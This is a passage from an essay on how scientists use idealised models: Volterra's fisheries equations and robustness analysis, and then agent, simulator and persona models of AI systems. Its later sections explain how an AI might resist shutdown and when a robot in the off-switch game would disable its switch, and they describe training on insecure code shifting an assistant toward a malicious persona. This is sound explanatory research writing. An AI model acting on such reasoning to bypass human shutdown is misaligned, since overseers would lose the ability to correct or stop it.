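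In this model both populations rise and fall in an endless cycle, but their averages are easy to find. Dividing the first equation by x gives the growth rate per prey fish, which is a − by. Over a full cycle the prey return to their starting number, so this growth rate must average zero. The average number of predators must therefore be a/b. The same reasoning with the second equation gives an average of c/d prey.

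With a = 1, b = 0.1, c = 0.5 and d = 0.02, and fish counted in thousands, the averages are 0.5/0.02 = 25 prey and 1/0.1 = 10 predators. If boats start catching both kinds of fish at a rate of 0.2, the prey's own growth rate drops from 1 to 0.8, and the predators' death rate rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The average number of prey then rises to 0.7/0.02 = 35, even though the boats are catching prey, and the average number of predators falls to 0.8/0.1 = 8.

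The equations also show why. A predator population holds steady when it gains as many fish from feeding as it loses to death. Fishing adds to the deaths, so the predators need more prey to hold steady, 35 instead of 25. Fishing also takes part of the prey's growth, and what remains can feed only 8 predators. Killing both species indiscriminately favours the prey, a result known as the Volterra principle. A wartime pause in fishing should therefore favour the predators, as the statistics appeared to show.

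The principle also applies to pest control. A spray that kills both a pest and the insects that feed on it may leave a farmer with more of the pest, and a record of past harvests alone would give the farmer no reason to suspect this. The model also shows when the principle stops applying. If the removal rate in the example went above 1, the prey would die faster than they could breed, and both populations would disappear.

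These predator-prey equations are not suitable for forecasting next year's catch. In them, prey without predators would multiply forever, and a predator surrounded by twice as many prey always eats twice as many. NIMBioS's *Predator-Prey Dynamics*, a teaching unit on the model, points out that real prey also run short of food and that no predator can eat without limit.

The event that Volterra wanted to explain is also in some doubt. *The Volterra Principle Generalized* notes that critics disputed the fishery figures on statistical grounds as early as 1927. If the shift never happened, the model doesn't explain it. It would still show what follows when two species interact in this way, so a biologist could look for the effect elsewhere.

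### Results that survive a change of model

When a model rests on unrealistic assumptions, some of its conclusions may be true of real fish and others may result only from how the modeller simplified, and a reader can't tell which are which by looking at the equations.

One way to find out is to change the simplifications and see which conclusions remain. Suppose the prey have a limited food supply, enough for 100 thousand fish. The first equation becomes x' = ax(1 − x/100) − bxy, and the other numbers stay as they were. The endless cycles disappear. After any disturbance, both populations now settle down to fixed levels. The effect of fishing, however, is still there:

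| Model | Without fishing | With fishing at rate 0.2 | Predators per 100 prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food for prey | 25 prey, 10 predators | 35 prey, 8 predators | falls from 40 to 23 |
| Limited food for prey | 25 prey, 7.5 predators | 35 prey, 4.5 predators | falls from 30 to 13 |

The same false assumption therefore matters a great deal for one conclusion and hardly at all for another. Using Volterra's model to argue that fish populations must cycle for ever relies on the assumption of unlimited food, but using it to argue that fishing favours the prey does not.

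Levins called a conclusion of the second type a robust theorem, and summed up the method as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He also gave an example of a theorem that is not robust. In a standard equation for a single species, faster breeding leads to a smaller average population, because the breeding rate in the equation also unintentionally controls how fast the population crashes when it is too large. Adding a constant risk of being eaten can reverse the result. If the environment supports 100 animals and predators remove them at a rate of 0.1, a species that breeds at rate 0.2 settles at 50 animals and one that breeds at 0.5 settles at 80. Levins compared the original result to looking at a printed map through a microscope and seeing the fibres of the paper, which have nothing to do with the country.

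In *The Robust Volterra Principle*, Weisberg and Reisman (2008) distinguished three ways to vary a model: changing the numbers, changing which causes it includes, and changing the whole mathematical framework. To change the framework, they used computer simulations that track each animal separately. The Volterra principle held under all three kinds of change.

*The Volterra Principle Generalized* replaced a collection of similar models with a single theorem. Within a broad class of predator–prey equations, fishing lowers the ratio of predators to prey as long as the prey don't breed faster per head as they become more numerous and each predator eats more when there is more prey. The theorem also shows where the principle can fail. Animals in a very small population may breed faster per head as their numbers grow, and some prey are toxic or get in each other's way, so that predators eat less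 when prey are plentiful. Weisberg and Reisman had stated the principle too broadly, because their version didn't rule out these cases.

The theorem is also limited because it concerns the point at which the two populations balance, and in some models the populations never stay near that point. Volterra extended the principle to many species, but only by assuming that every species is either a predator or prey. That assumption fails in a sea full of medium-sized fish that eat small fish and get eaten by large ones.

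Orzack and Sober doubted that agreement among models gives a reason to believe the result. If every model in the set is false, the result they share may be false too. This is correct, and Levins accepted in his reply that comparing models can't replace evidence from nature. But the comparison removes one specific reason for doubt. A biologist who suspected that the principle depended on unlimited food can now drop that suspicion and check the assumptions that all the models share.

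People can make the same check on models of AI. The bank may get the same warning about its new instructions whether it treats the assistant as an agent that wants approval or as an author playing a character. In that case the warning doesn't depend on which model is right. It could still be wrong if both models rest on the same false assumption, such as that the assistant behaves consistently from one chat to the next.

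### Whether falsehoods help people understand

Philosophers agree that people have learned something from Volterra's model. They disagree about whether its false assumptions deserve any of the credit.

Catherine Elgin thinks some false assumptions aid understanding, and she calls them "felicitous falsehoods". *What's so special about empirical adequacy?* (Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright, 2017) describes how she thinks they work. A false assumption can remove complications and so make it easier to see a feature that the model shares with its target. A more accurate model would have the same feature, but the complications would hide it. The paper's example is a family of economic models that assume all consumers are identical. Identical people have no reason to trade with each other, so the models predict that the volume of trade is zero, which is absurd. Economists still use them to study booms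 and recessions, because differences between individuals would hide the average behaviour that is supposed to drive the cycle.

Angela Potochnik argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that science aims at understanding more than at truth, and that idealisations contribute directly to understanding. On her account, the world contains far more causes than anyone can think about at once, and scientists look for patterns among a few of them. To do this, they treat many other causes as if they were absent, including some that have large effects.

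Michael Strevens gives falsehoods a smaller role in *Depth* (2008). One of his examples is the textbook explanation of why halving a gas's volume doubles its pressure. The explanation assumes that the molecules never collide with each other, although they do so constantly. According to Strevens, this false assumption is a way of telling the reader something true, that collisions make no difference to the result.

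Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan argued in *Idealizations and Understanding* (2019) that the false parts of a model only make it more convenient to use, and that all the understanding it provides comes from the true parts.

We can compare these views using the fish example. If Strevens and Khalifa are right, it should be possible to remove the falsehood and keep the understanding. The 2017 theorem comes close to doing this. It replaces the false assumption of unlimited food with a much weaker condition, that crowding doesn't speed up breeding, which is true of many real populations. A biologist who knows the theorem understands the effect of fishing at least as well as Volterra did, and also knows when to expect exceptions. But the theorem came about ninety years after the model, and its proof generalises work that started from Volterra's equations. The falsehood therefore seems to have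 been more than convenient, because it helped researchers reach the truth, though Elgin and Potochnik claim more for it than that.

On Strevens's account, someone who explains a chatbot's behaviour by saying that it "wants" to please its users may ignore whether it has real desires only if the answer makes no difference to that behaviour. She can't assume this, because the answer may make no difference to whether the chatbot praises a bad poem but a large difference to what it does when praise conflicts with another goal.

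### Useful theories that predict badly

Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright go beyond false assumptions and defend theories whose predictions are mostly wrong. Philosophers usually require correct predictions first, and consider simplicity and other virtues only for theories that meet this requirement. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright compare this to insisting on a Swiss Army knife to cut bread, when a bread knife costs less and cuts bread better.

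Simplified models can do several jobs well besides prediction. One is to give a partly correct picture. Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom has electrons circling a nucleus as planets circle the sun. Under the physics of the time, the electrons would lose energy and spiral inwards, so the model wrongly predicted that every atom would collapse. But it was right that the positive charge sits in a small nucleus with electrons around it, while the rival "plum pudding" model wrongly spread that charge throughout the atom. Students can also learn from the failure of Rutherford's model, because it shows them one way that atoms cannot be.

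Simplified models can also reveal possibilities that nobody had thought of. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. He moved a coin only if at least two-thirds of its neighbours were of the other kind, a rule that represented people who were content to be in a modest minority. The coins still ended up in separate blocks. The model shows that strong prejudice isn't the only possible cause of segregation, so a researcher can't infer strong prejudice from a map of a segregated city alone. It doesn't predict where anyone will live or show that mild preferences caused segregation in any actual city. The off-switch game, a small mathematical model of a machine that can prevent people from turning it off, is useful to AI researchers in a similar way.

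George Akerlof's model of used cars shows what would happen in a market where sellers know the condition of their cars and buyers don't. Buyers offer a price based on average quality, so owners of better-than-average cars refuse to sell. That lowers the average, buyers reduce their offers, and the cycle repeats until the market collapses. Real used-car markets survive, partly because dealers care about their reputations. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright point out that the model could still explain why a market works well in a country that forces sellers to disclose every fault, even though the law there has removed the mechanism the model describes.

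Their third group of examples concerns practical control, and the argument here is less radical than it looks. They cite the econometrician David Hendry, who recommends false models for forecasting parts of the economy where causes change often and unpredictably, because these models adapt quickly after a change. This advantage is distinct from lower variance. But Hendry's models are useful because they forecast their chosen targets well, which is all that Friedman asked of a theory. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright agree that a model must be right about whatever its user relies on, and reject only the demand that it also be right about most other things. Their position is related to adequacy for purpose, which the philosopher Wendy Parker has worked out in detail.

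People often don't know in advance which of a model's predictions they will rely on, so Hausman's example of the used-car buyer is a difficulty for Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright. They reply that searching for a theory that gets everything right is expensive and may fail. They would rather use models where experience shows the models work, build prototypes, and check repeatedly when people's welfare is at stake. This advice is sound for someone who can build a prototype, but less useful to someone thinking about an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

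### Simple models and opaque ones

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a shortage of evidence connecting a model to its target, which she calls link uncertainty, usually limits understanding much more than the model's complexity does. On her view, people can learn from a model without being able to follow every step, even if it is more complex than the examples so far, which are all simple enough to write on a blackboard.

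She compares two neural networks that are about equally opaque, since nobody can follow either one in detail. One sorts photographs of skin growths into cancerous and harmless. Doctors already have plenty of evidence linking a growth's appearance to cancer, so the network's success can add to their understanding. The other guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its makers suggested that the result supported a theory about prenatal hormones, but no comparable evidence links face shape to sexual orientation, and the network could have been picking up grooming or the style of the photograph.

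Even if Sullivan's argument is right, opacity can still do harm. Vafa's network for planetary orbits had an excellent link to its subject, but someone able to read its rules might have foreseen that it would fail on forces.

Her point also applies to models that are easy to follow. "Parrot" is a far simpler model of a chatbot than a wiring diagram of the network, and anyone can work out what a parrot would do. But being easy to follow is not evidence that the model describes how the chatbot works. Sullivan recognises a similar weakness in Schelling's checkerboard. Everyone can see how the coins separate, but studies of real neighbourhoods are needed to find out whether people separate for the same reason.

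### Telling a useful model from an excuse

These other benefits give people an easy way to defend a model that fails. If its forecasts are wrong, they can say it was meant to give insight rather than forecasts. People enjoy feeling that they understand something, but that feeling doesn't show that they do.

Levins proposed a tougher standard, that a model should be judged by whether it generates "good testable hypotheses relevant to important problems". The philosopher Imre Lakatos developed a similar idea in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). He thought that scientists are right not to abandon a theory at its first wrong prediction, and that we should judge how they repair it. He called a research programme progressive if its repairs predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if each repair only explains away the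 latest failure.

The discovery of Neptune is a good example of a progressive repair. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory said it should. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where to look. In 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of that spot. He later tried the same repair for Mercury and predicted a planet named Vulcan, which nobody ever found. If astronomers had then declared Vulcan invisible, without suggesting another way to detect it, they would have been protecting the theory in the way Lakatos condemned.

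These ideas suggest three signs of usefulness that someone else can check.

The first criterion is that the model leads to new questions that a test could answer. Volterra's equations meet it because they lead people to ask how pesticides affect pests. Questions are easy to produce, though, even from astrology, so they count in a model's favour only if people would probably not have asked them otherwise and the answers matter.

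The second sign is that the model gets the direction of effects right, even if it can't give their size. The bank analyst's colleague, who thinks of the assistant as an author playing a clerk, expects breezier instructions to make it invent more answers. Suppose the bank asks each version of the assistant about 100 fees that are missing from its documents, and it makes up 6 answers under the old instructions and 15 under the new ones. The colleague would be right about the direction, but one success is weak evidence, because a coin toss between "more" and "fewer" would be right half the time. Five successes out of five would be stronger evidence, since coin tosses would all be right only once in 32 attempts.

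He has to write down the direction he predicts beforehand. If the assistant invents fewer answers under the new instructions, he could say that a breezy clerk feels relaxed about admitting ignorance. The author model is flexible enough to allow this, so the explanation is worth little by itself. It becomes a progressive repair if he then predicts something new, such as that a clerk who is anxious to please will invent more fees than a relaxed one, and the bank finds he is right.

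The third sign is that the conclusion still holds when assumptions made only for convenience are changed. For a mathematical model, checking this means redoing the calculation, as with the prey's food supply. For a verbal model of an AI system, it may mean asking whether the conclusion still follows if the "author" has no intentions, or if the "agent" pursues its goals only some of the time. If the conclusion no longer follows, it may still be true, but the model is no longer a reason to believe it.

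None of these signs is immediately conclusive. Lakatos allowed that a degenerating programme can recover, and Paul Feyerabend objected that this makes the standard empty, because the programme's supporters can always ask for more time. Feyerabend had a point about science as a whole, where nobody sets a deadline, but a bank can set one. It can give the colleague six months and a fixed number of tests, then go back to relying on the tally if the bank has learned nothing from the author model that it hadn't learned from the tally.

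## Treating an AI system as an agent with goals

The bank could also treat its assistant as an agent that wants customers' approval. It would then predict the assistant's replies by asking what someone with that desire and the same information would do. People predict one another this way all the time, and they easily extend the method to software.

Treating an AI system as an agent with goals means taking the intentional stance, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett compares in *Real Patterns* (1991) with two other ways of predicting a system's behavior. Someone who takes the physical stance toward a chess computer works out from the laws of physics what its circuits will do. With the design stance, she assumes that the program works as its makers intended and predicts its moves from its rules. With the intentional stance, she ignores the circuits and rules, assumes that the computer wants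 to win, and looks for a good move.

The physical stance gives the most reliable predictions and takes the most effort, while the intentional stance ranks lowest on both. Dennett estimated that the intentional stance usually rules out only about 90% of a chess player's legal moves, which would leave three in a position with thirty. The physical stance would leave one, but it would take more arithmetic than anyone could do by hand. For a language model, the closest equivalent of the physical stance is running a complete copy of its weights.

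### When a rough description is good enough

Dennett asked when an error-prone description still picks out something real. He began with a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows a set of black bars. A computer then adds errors at random.

Someone who wants to send this picture can list every dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Or she can send the rule for the bars with a list of exceptions. If nine dots break the rule, she needs about ten bits to give the position of each, so the message takes about 90 bits plus a few more for the rule. If half the dots break it, the rule doesn't shorten the message. Dennett counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

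Two people can reasonably choose different descriptions of the same data. Dennett imagined Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series that mostly follows a simple rule. Jones uses the rule and treats every exception as noise. Brown has found a complicated pattern in some of the exceptions, so he makes fewer mistakes but takes longer over each bet.

Suppose a correct bet wins £1 and a wrong one loses £1. Jones is wrong a third of the time and gains about 33p a bet on average. Brown is wrong 5% of the time and gains 90p. If Jones can place 30 bets an hour and Brown only 10, Jones makes £10 an hour and Brown makes £9. But if a wrong bet loses £2, Jones only breaks even, while Brown still makes £8.50. A customer who thinks of the assistant as eager to please is in Jones's position, because she needs a quick guess and a wrong one would do little harm. An engineer deciding whether the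 assistant may move money between accounts should use Brown's slower but more accurate method.

Treating a system as an agent can greatly reduce the calculation needed to predict what it will do. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each cell switches on or off at every tick according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, and one estimate is that a version that also copies itself would need about 10 trillion cells. Dennett imagined such an arrangement playing chess. To predict the next move, an observer who knew only the rule for cells would have to calculate the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. An observer who recognised a chess player could guess the move in her head, though she would sometimes be wrong, because the chess program might play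 badly or a stray group of cells might drift in and break the machine.

Dennett held that two observers could attribute different beliefs and desires to the same person, predict that person's behavior equally well over the long run, and still disagree about particular cases, including important ones. He thought there might then be no further fact about which observer was right, a conclusion many philosophers dislike. Jerry Fodor, by contrast, held that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain. On Dennett's view, whether the assistant really wants approval may have no answer beyond how well that description predicts its behavior and how much effort it saves.

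His standard is lenient, though, because there are infinitely many ways to divide data into pattern and noise. It is easy to show that the intentional stance beats a complete list of a system's actions, but harder to show that it beats a good description that doesn't mention goals.

### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned that test into a calculation. The paper calls a system a device when it is described by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an agent when it is described by a goal. Every system fits both descriptions, but usually one is simpler. "It wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, so a physical description works better. For the neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than the vast list of numbers needed to describe it as a device. A thermostat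 is a borderline case because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

Their test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is an agent, it heads for one of the balloons by a shortest route and makes mistakes at some unknown rate. If it is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the cell in front of it. Orseau and colleagues give the two hypotheses equal odds at the start and then apply Bayes' rule:

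probability of an agent = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed moves if the triangle is an agent, and D is their probability if it is a device.

Suppose the triangle moves up ten times through empty cells and reaches the red balloon, and up was the only best move each time. An observer who assumes the triangle is an agent gives red a 1/4 chance of being the goal. She doesn't know the error rate, so she gives the first correct move a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4 and so on, because each good move is evidence that mistakes are rare. The product for the ten moves is 1/11, so A is 1/44 if we ignore the other balloons. An observer who assumes the triangle is a device has to learn what it does when it has just moved up and faces an empty cell. It has four options, so she gives the first move 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6 and so on, and D is 1/286. The probability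 that the triangle is an agent is then 87%.

Now suppose a wall forces the triangle to turn right halfway along. The goal hasn't changed, so A is still 1/44. But the second observer has to learn separately what the device does when moving up, when it meets the wall and when moving right, so D falls to 1/7,840. The probability that the triangle is an agent rises above 99%. Assuming a goal helps when one goal accounts for behavior in many situations that would otherwise each need a separate rule.

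Orseau and colleagues tried several paths. Converted into odds, their results are:

| What the triangle did | Odds |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Over 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to a balloon | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Changed target on the way, if agents may change goals | About 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
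| Changed target on the way, if agents may not | About a trillion to 1 for a device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The wandering path counts as stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one. It was longer, so it gave more chances to compare the hypotheses' predictions, and the balloon it led to was hard to reach by accident.

The last three rows show why these probabilities need caution. The same path can indicate that the triangle is almost certainly an agent or almost certainly a device, depending on whether the observer allows agents to change their minds. A triangle that moves at random has a 92% probability of being a device, even though neither hypothesis predicts its movement well, because the calculation includes only those two hypotheses. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's background knowledge and call the probability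 subjective for that reason.

### How much a goal helps to predict

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how much better a goal predicts a system's behavior than random guessing does. It does not compare the goal with a rival description.

In their simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row with cheese to its left or right, and walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. To calculate its MEG, one first picks a decision, which way the mouse goes, and a possible target, getting the cheese. One then works out how mice of every level of skill would behave if they were after cheese and were otherwise as random as possible. ("Entropy" measures randomness, hence the name.) If the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1, a mouse chooses each direction with a probability proportional to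 exp(β × worth), where β stands for skill. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and at β = ln 2 it finds the cheese 80% of the time, so that value predicts this mouse best. The last step is to score those predictions by the average logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and to subtract the score for random guessing:

- cheese-seeking mouse: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50
- random guessing: ln 0.5 = −0.69
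- MEG: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour depends just as strongly on where the cheese is. A system scores 0 for any target it can't affect. If the goal is unknown, one can try many possible goals and keep the highest score.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated agent that has to cross a small, windy grid without falling off a cliff. When they made the agent choose its moves at random more often, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal area, the agent still played perfectly, but its score for reaching the goal fell because more ways of moving would have got there by luck. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because it kept heading for the nearest goal squares, a much smaller target.

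The result depends heavily on the choice of target. If the supposed goal is to take exactly the actions the system takes, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say there would be little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. The bank would have to pick a target outside the assistant's replies, such as the rating a customer leaves afterwards.

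A MEG score also describes only the conditions of the test. A mouse that follows the smell of cheese and one that follows a lamp above the cheese will score the same until somebody moves the lamp. This is Hausman's problem with the test drive again. MacDermott and colleagues suggest changing the environment to see which goal still predicts behaviour. They also think that inspecting the algorithm inside a network could reveal its goal more reliably than observing its behaviour, though they describe that research as at a very early stage.

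So far these measures have worked on triangles and simulated mice. Calculating MEG requires running many alternative behaviors in the same environment, which may take too much computing power for anything complicated.

### Consistent preferences in language models

Researchers can ask language models directly about their preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and required each model to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which it would prefer.

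They then gave each description a score, or utility, in much the same way that chess federations rate players from their results. The score has an average μ and a spread σ, and the probability that a model chooses x over y is

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If x is one point above y and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. If its choices are contradictory, no set of scores will predict them well.

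The scores better predicted the choices of models that were more capable, as measured by MMLU, a wide-ranging multiple-choice exam. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, where a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three options, but the most capable models produced one in less than 1%. These models also treated gambles more consistently, so that the score of a 50% chance of $100 was closer to halfway between the scores of $100 and nothing.

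Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense, and that the models are doing more than repeating biases from their training text. The consistency they found counts against the crudest version of the parrot model, which predicts a jumble of borrowed opinions, but the experiment doesn't provide enough support for the claim about values.

Some of the trend may come from the question format. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a weak model that mostly answers "A" will look indifferent between all the options. A stronger model that reads both options properly will look more decisive, even if training has given it no firmer values. The models also had no way to answer "neither".

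A consistent ranking could also come from the training text. People mostly write as if health is better than illness and peace is better than war, and a network that has learned this can rank outcomes without trying to bring any of them about. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar preferences, and they suspect overlapping training data is the reason. The ranking also doesn't establish whether the preferences belong to the network or to the assistant character it plays.

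The most striking results are the least secure. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They got this figure by fitting a curve to its scores for different numbers of lives:

utility = a ln(number of lives) + b

If two countries have the same a and differ only in b, the exchange rate between them is exp((difference in b) / a). If a is 1, a tenfold rate requires a gap of 2.3 in b. If a is 0.1, a gap of 0.23 is enough. A model whose answers hardly depend on whether 10 or 100 people are saved will therefore show huge exchange rates from small differences between countries. The preference for one country may still exist and matter, but "ten to one" makes it sound like a deliberate judgment about the relative value of lives.

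Choosing between "A" and "B" is also very different from acting. Mazeika and colleagues tested something slightly closer to acting by asking open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The most capable models named the option with their own highest score more than 60% of the time. The scores therefore help predict what a model will say in a different format. Testing whether they also predict what it will do requires giving it tools, a task and a chance to affect the outcome.

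### Instrumental goals

As well as making predictions, the agent model has prompted questions about AI that people might not otherwise have asked. The most influential came from Stephen Omohundro in 2008. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarises his argument that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent still exists, so a machine may try to avoid being switched off even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Self-preservation is then an instrumental goal, one that serves some other goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Others replied that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless its makers explicitly program it to preserve itself.

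People who treat an AI system as an agent with goals can test whether it values some situations only for what they lead to. No trend curve would have suggested this question. Mazeika and colleagues tested it with 20 small scenarios in which one starting point led to a good outcome more often than another, for example 70% of the time instead of 20%. The more capable the model, the more closely its scores for the starting points matched what one would expect if they mattered only for where they led. The pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

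They also asked about futures in which a model's preferences had reversed. More capable models ranked these futures lower when the reversal affected a strong preference, roughly as one would expect from Omohundro's argument. However, more capable models mostly gave lower scores to outcomes that would give an AI power through physical force. Mazeika and colleagues say these results don't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

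Consistent preferences don't imply that a system pursues goals or will acquire Omohundro's instrumental ones, although some people argue that they do. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, one can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function, if the function is peculiar enough. For example, a robot that turns right at every wall maximises the number of times it turns right at walls. Its perfect consistency gives no reason to expect it to guard its power supply.

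A thermostat is a simpler example of the same point. Saying that it "wants the room at 20 degrees" is a good way to predict when the heating will come on, but nobody expects it to stop people from unplugging it, because it has no information about plugs and no way to affect them. Omohundro's argument requires an agent that has a goal about the state of the world, can tell that being switched off would get in the way of that goal, and can do something about it. An assistant that ranks outcomes when asked may meet none of these conditions, while one that works for days on a task with access to a company's computers could meet all of them.

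### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a small mathematical model to find out when such an agent would resist being switched off. A robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, disabling its off switch if necessary. It can propose the plan and wait for a human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

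Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to her. If the robot acts at once, the average result is ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 1. If it waits and she always decides correctly, she allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so the average is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, even without a special rule about obedience, because her decision gives it information about what she wants.

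People make mistakes, so suppose that she decides wrongly with probability e. Half the time the plan is good, and she allows it with probability 1 − e. Half the time it is bad, and she allows it with probability e. Waiting is then worth

½ × 10(1 − e) − ½ × 8e = 5 − 9e

Waiting is worth more than 1 only if e is below 4/9, or about 44%. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 0.5 and the robot should disable the switch, because being switched off for reasons unconnected with the plan is no different, to the robot, from being shut down by accident.

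The robot's confidence matters as much as her reliability:

| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a reliable human | Waiting is better if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 44% |
| 70% | 4.6 | 7.0 | 26% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting for the human, and it should bypass her if there is any chance that she will stop it by mistake. Omohundro was therefore right that agents resist being switched off, even if nobody programmed them to, when they are certain of their objective and doubt the person who can switch them off. But having a goal isn't enough by itself to make an agent resist.

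Sometimes it is better for the robot not to wait for a human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Designers also cannot solve the problem by making every robot as unsure as possible. If a plan is certain to be worth 10 and the human wrongly stops it one time in ten, a robot that always asks earns 9 on average instead of 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the robot has more plans to choose from.

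The game simplifies a lot by giving the robot a single decision and making the human its only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with another source might disable the switch, use that source to learn what she wants, and then decide. Their calculations for imperfect humans also assume that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise and that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game without them, for any pattern of beliefs and human errors. The robot's choice then depends on only five quantities. Levins recommended this kind of check, and it shows that the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability still matter without those assumptions, although both versions assume a robot that calculates expected value.

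Nobody could use the game to forecast how often a particular assistant will override its users, because ordinary training doesn't require a language model to estimate what people want and account for its uncertainty in this way. Like Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, the game shows that a result, in this case about shutdown, is possible without the cause people had assumed, and it helps people decide what to measure.

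Suppose the bank lets its assistant block a suspicious payment or refer it to a clerk. The bank can vary the strength of the fraud evidence and what the assistant knows about the clerk's past mistakes. If the assistant resembles the robot in the game, it will refer fewer payments when the evidence is strong and when the clerk is unreliable. If it refers one payment in ten regardless of either factor, it is following a habit, and the agent model is the wrong one for predicting it. The bank should repeat the test whenever the developer releases a new version. A more capable assistant may be surer of its judgements, and in the game a surer robot tolerates fewer human errors before it stops asking, even though its goal is the same.

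## Treating a language model as an author simulating characters

Mazeika and colleagues found that capable language models rank outcomes consistently, but their experiment couldn't show whose ranking it was. A novelist can write a miser who always chooses money over friendship without being a miser herself. Some researchers similarly model the network as an author and the assistant as one of many characters it can write, with any goals belonging to the character. The intentional stance can then work well on the assistant even if the network has no goals of its own.

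### From simulators to personas

The pseudonymous writer janus popularized the idea with "Simulators", a September 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong. Janus thought it made little sense to ask what a base model wants, since it continues whatever text it receives. People who worried about AI at the time mostly asked that question about advanced systems. Given the opening of a quarrel, a base model will write both sides. Janus compared its characters to objects moving according to the laws of physics, and the network to the laws themselves, which don't favor any object.

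Murray Shanahan and two colleagues applied the idea to chatbots in *Role play with large language models* (2023). One of their examples is a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has supposedly thought of an object. When the player gives up, the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. A person would have had one object in mind from the start, but the network only has to continue the dialogue plausibly. Shanahan and his colleagues suggested that it maintains a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on. They warned that a network only playing a character who fears being switched off could still do real harm if it can send emails or spend money.

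In February 2026 Marks and colleagues named the idea the persona selection model, without claiming it was original. They argue that pre-training teaches a network to simulate characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and robots from films, because it needs to do so to continue a text. For example, to continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, the network has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, which they call the Assistant. Under this model, one predicts what an AI product will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

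### What sort of character would write this?

The persona selection model also covers how training changes an assistant. Each training example pairs an input with an output, and training on it should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond to that input with that output. Marks and colleagues describe this as updating on evidence, much as in Bayes' rule.

Suppose a network starts with a 97% probability that the Assistant is conscientious, 2% that it is careless and 1% that it is malicious. Developers then train the network on programs with security holes that the user didn't ask for. A conscientious programmer leaves such a hole in 1% of programs, a careless one in 20% and a malicious one in 80%.

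| | Conscientious | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| After one program with a hole | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| After two | 1% | 11% | 88% |

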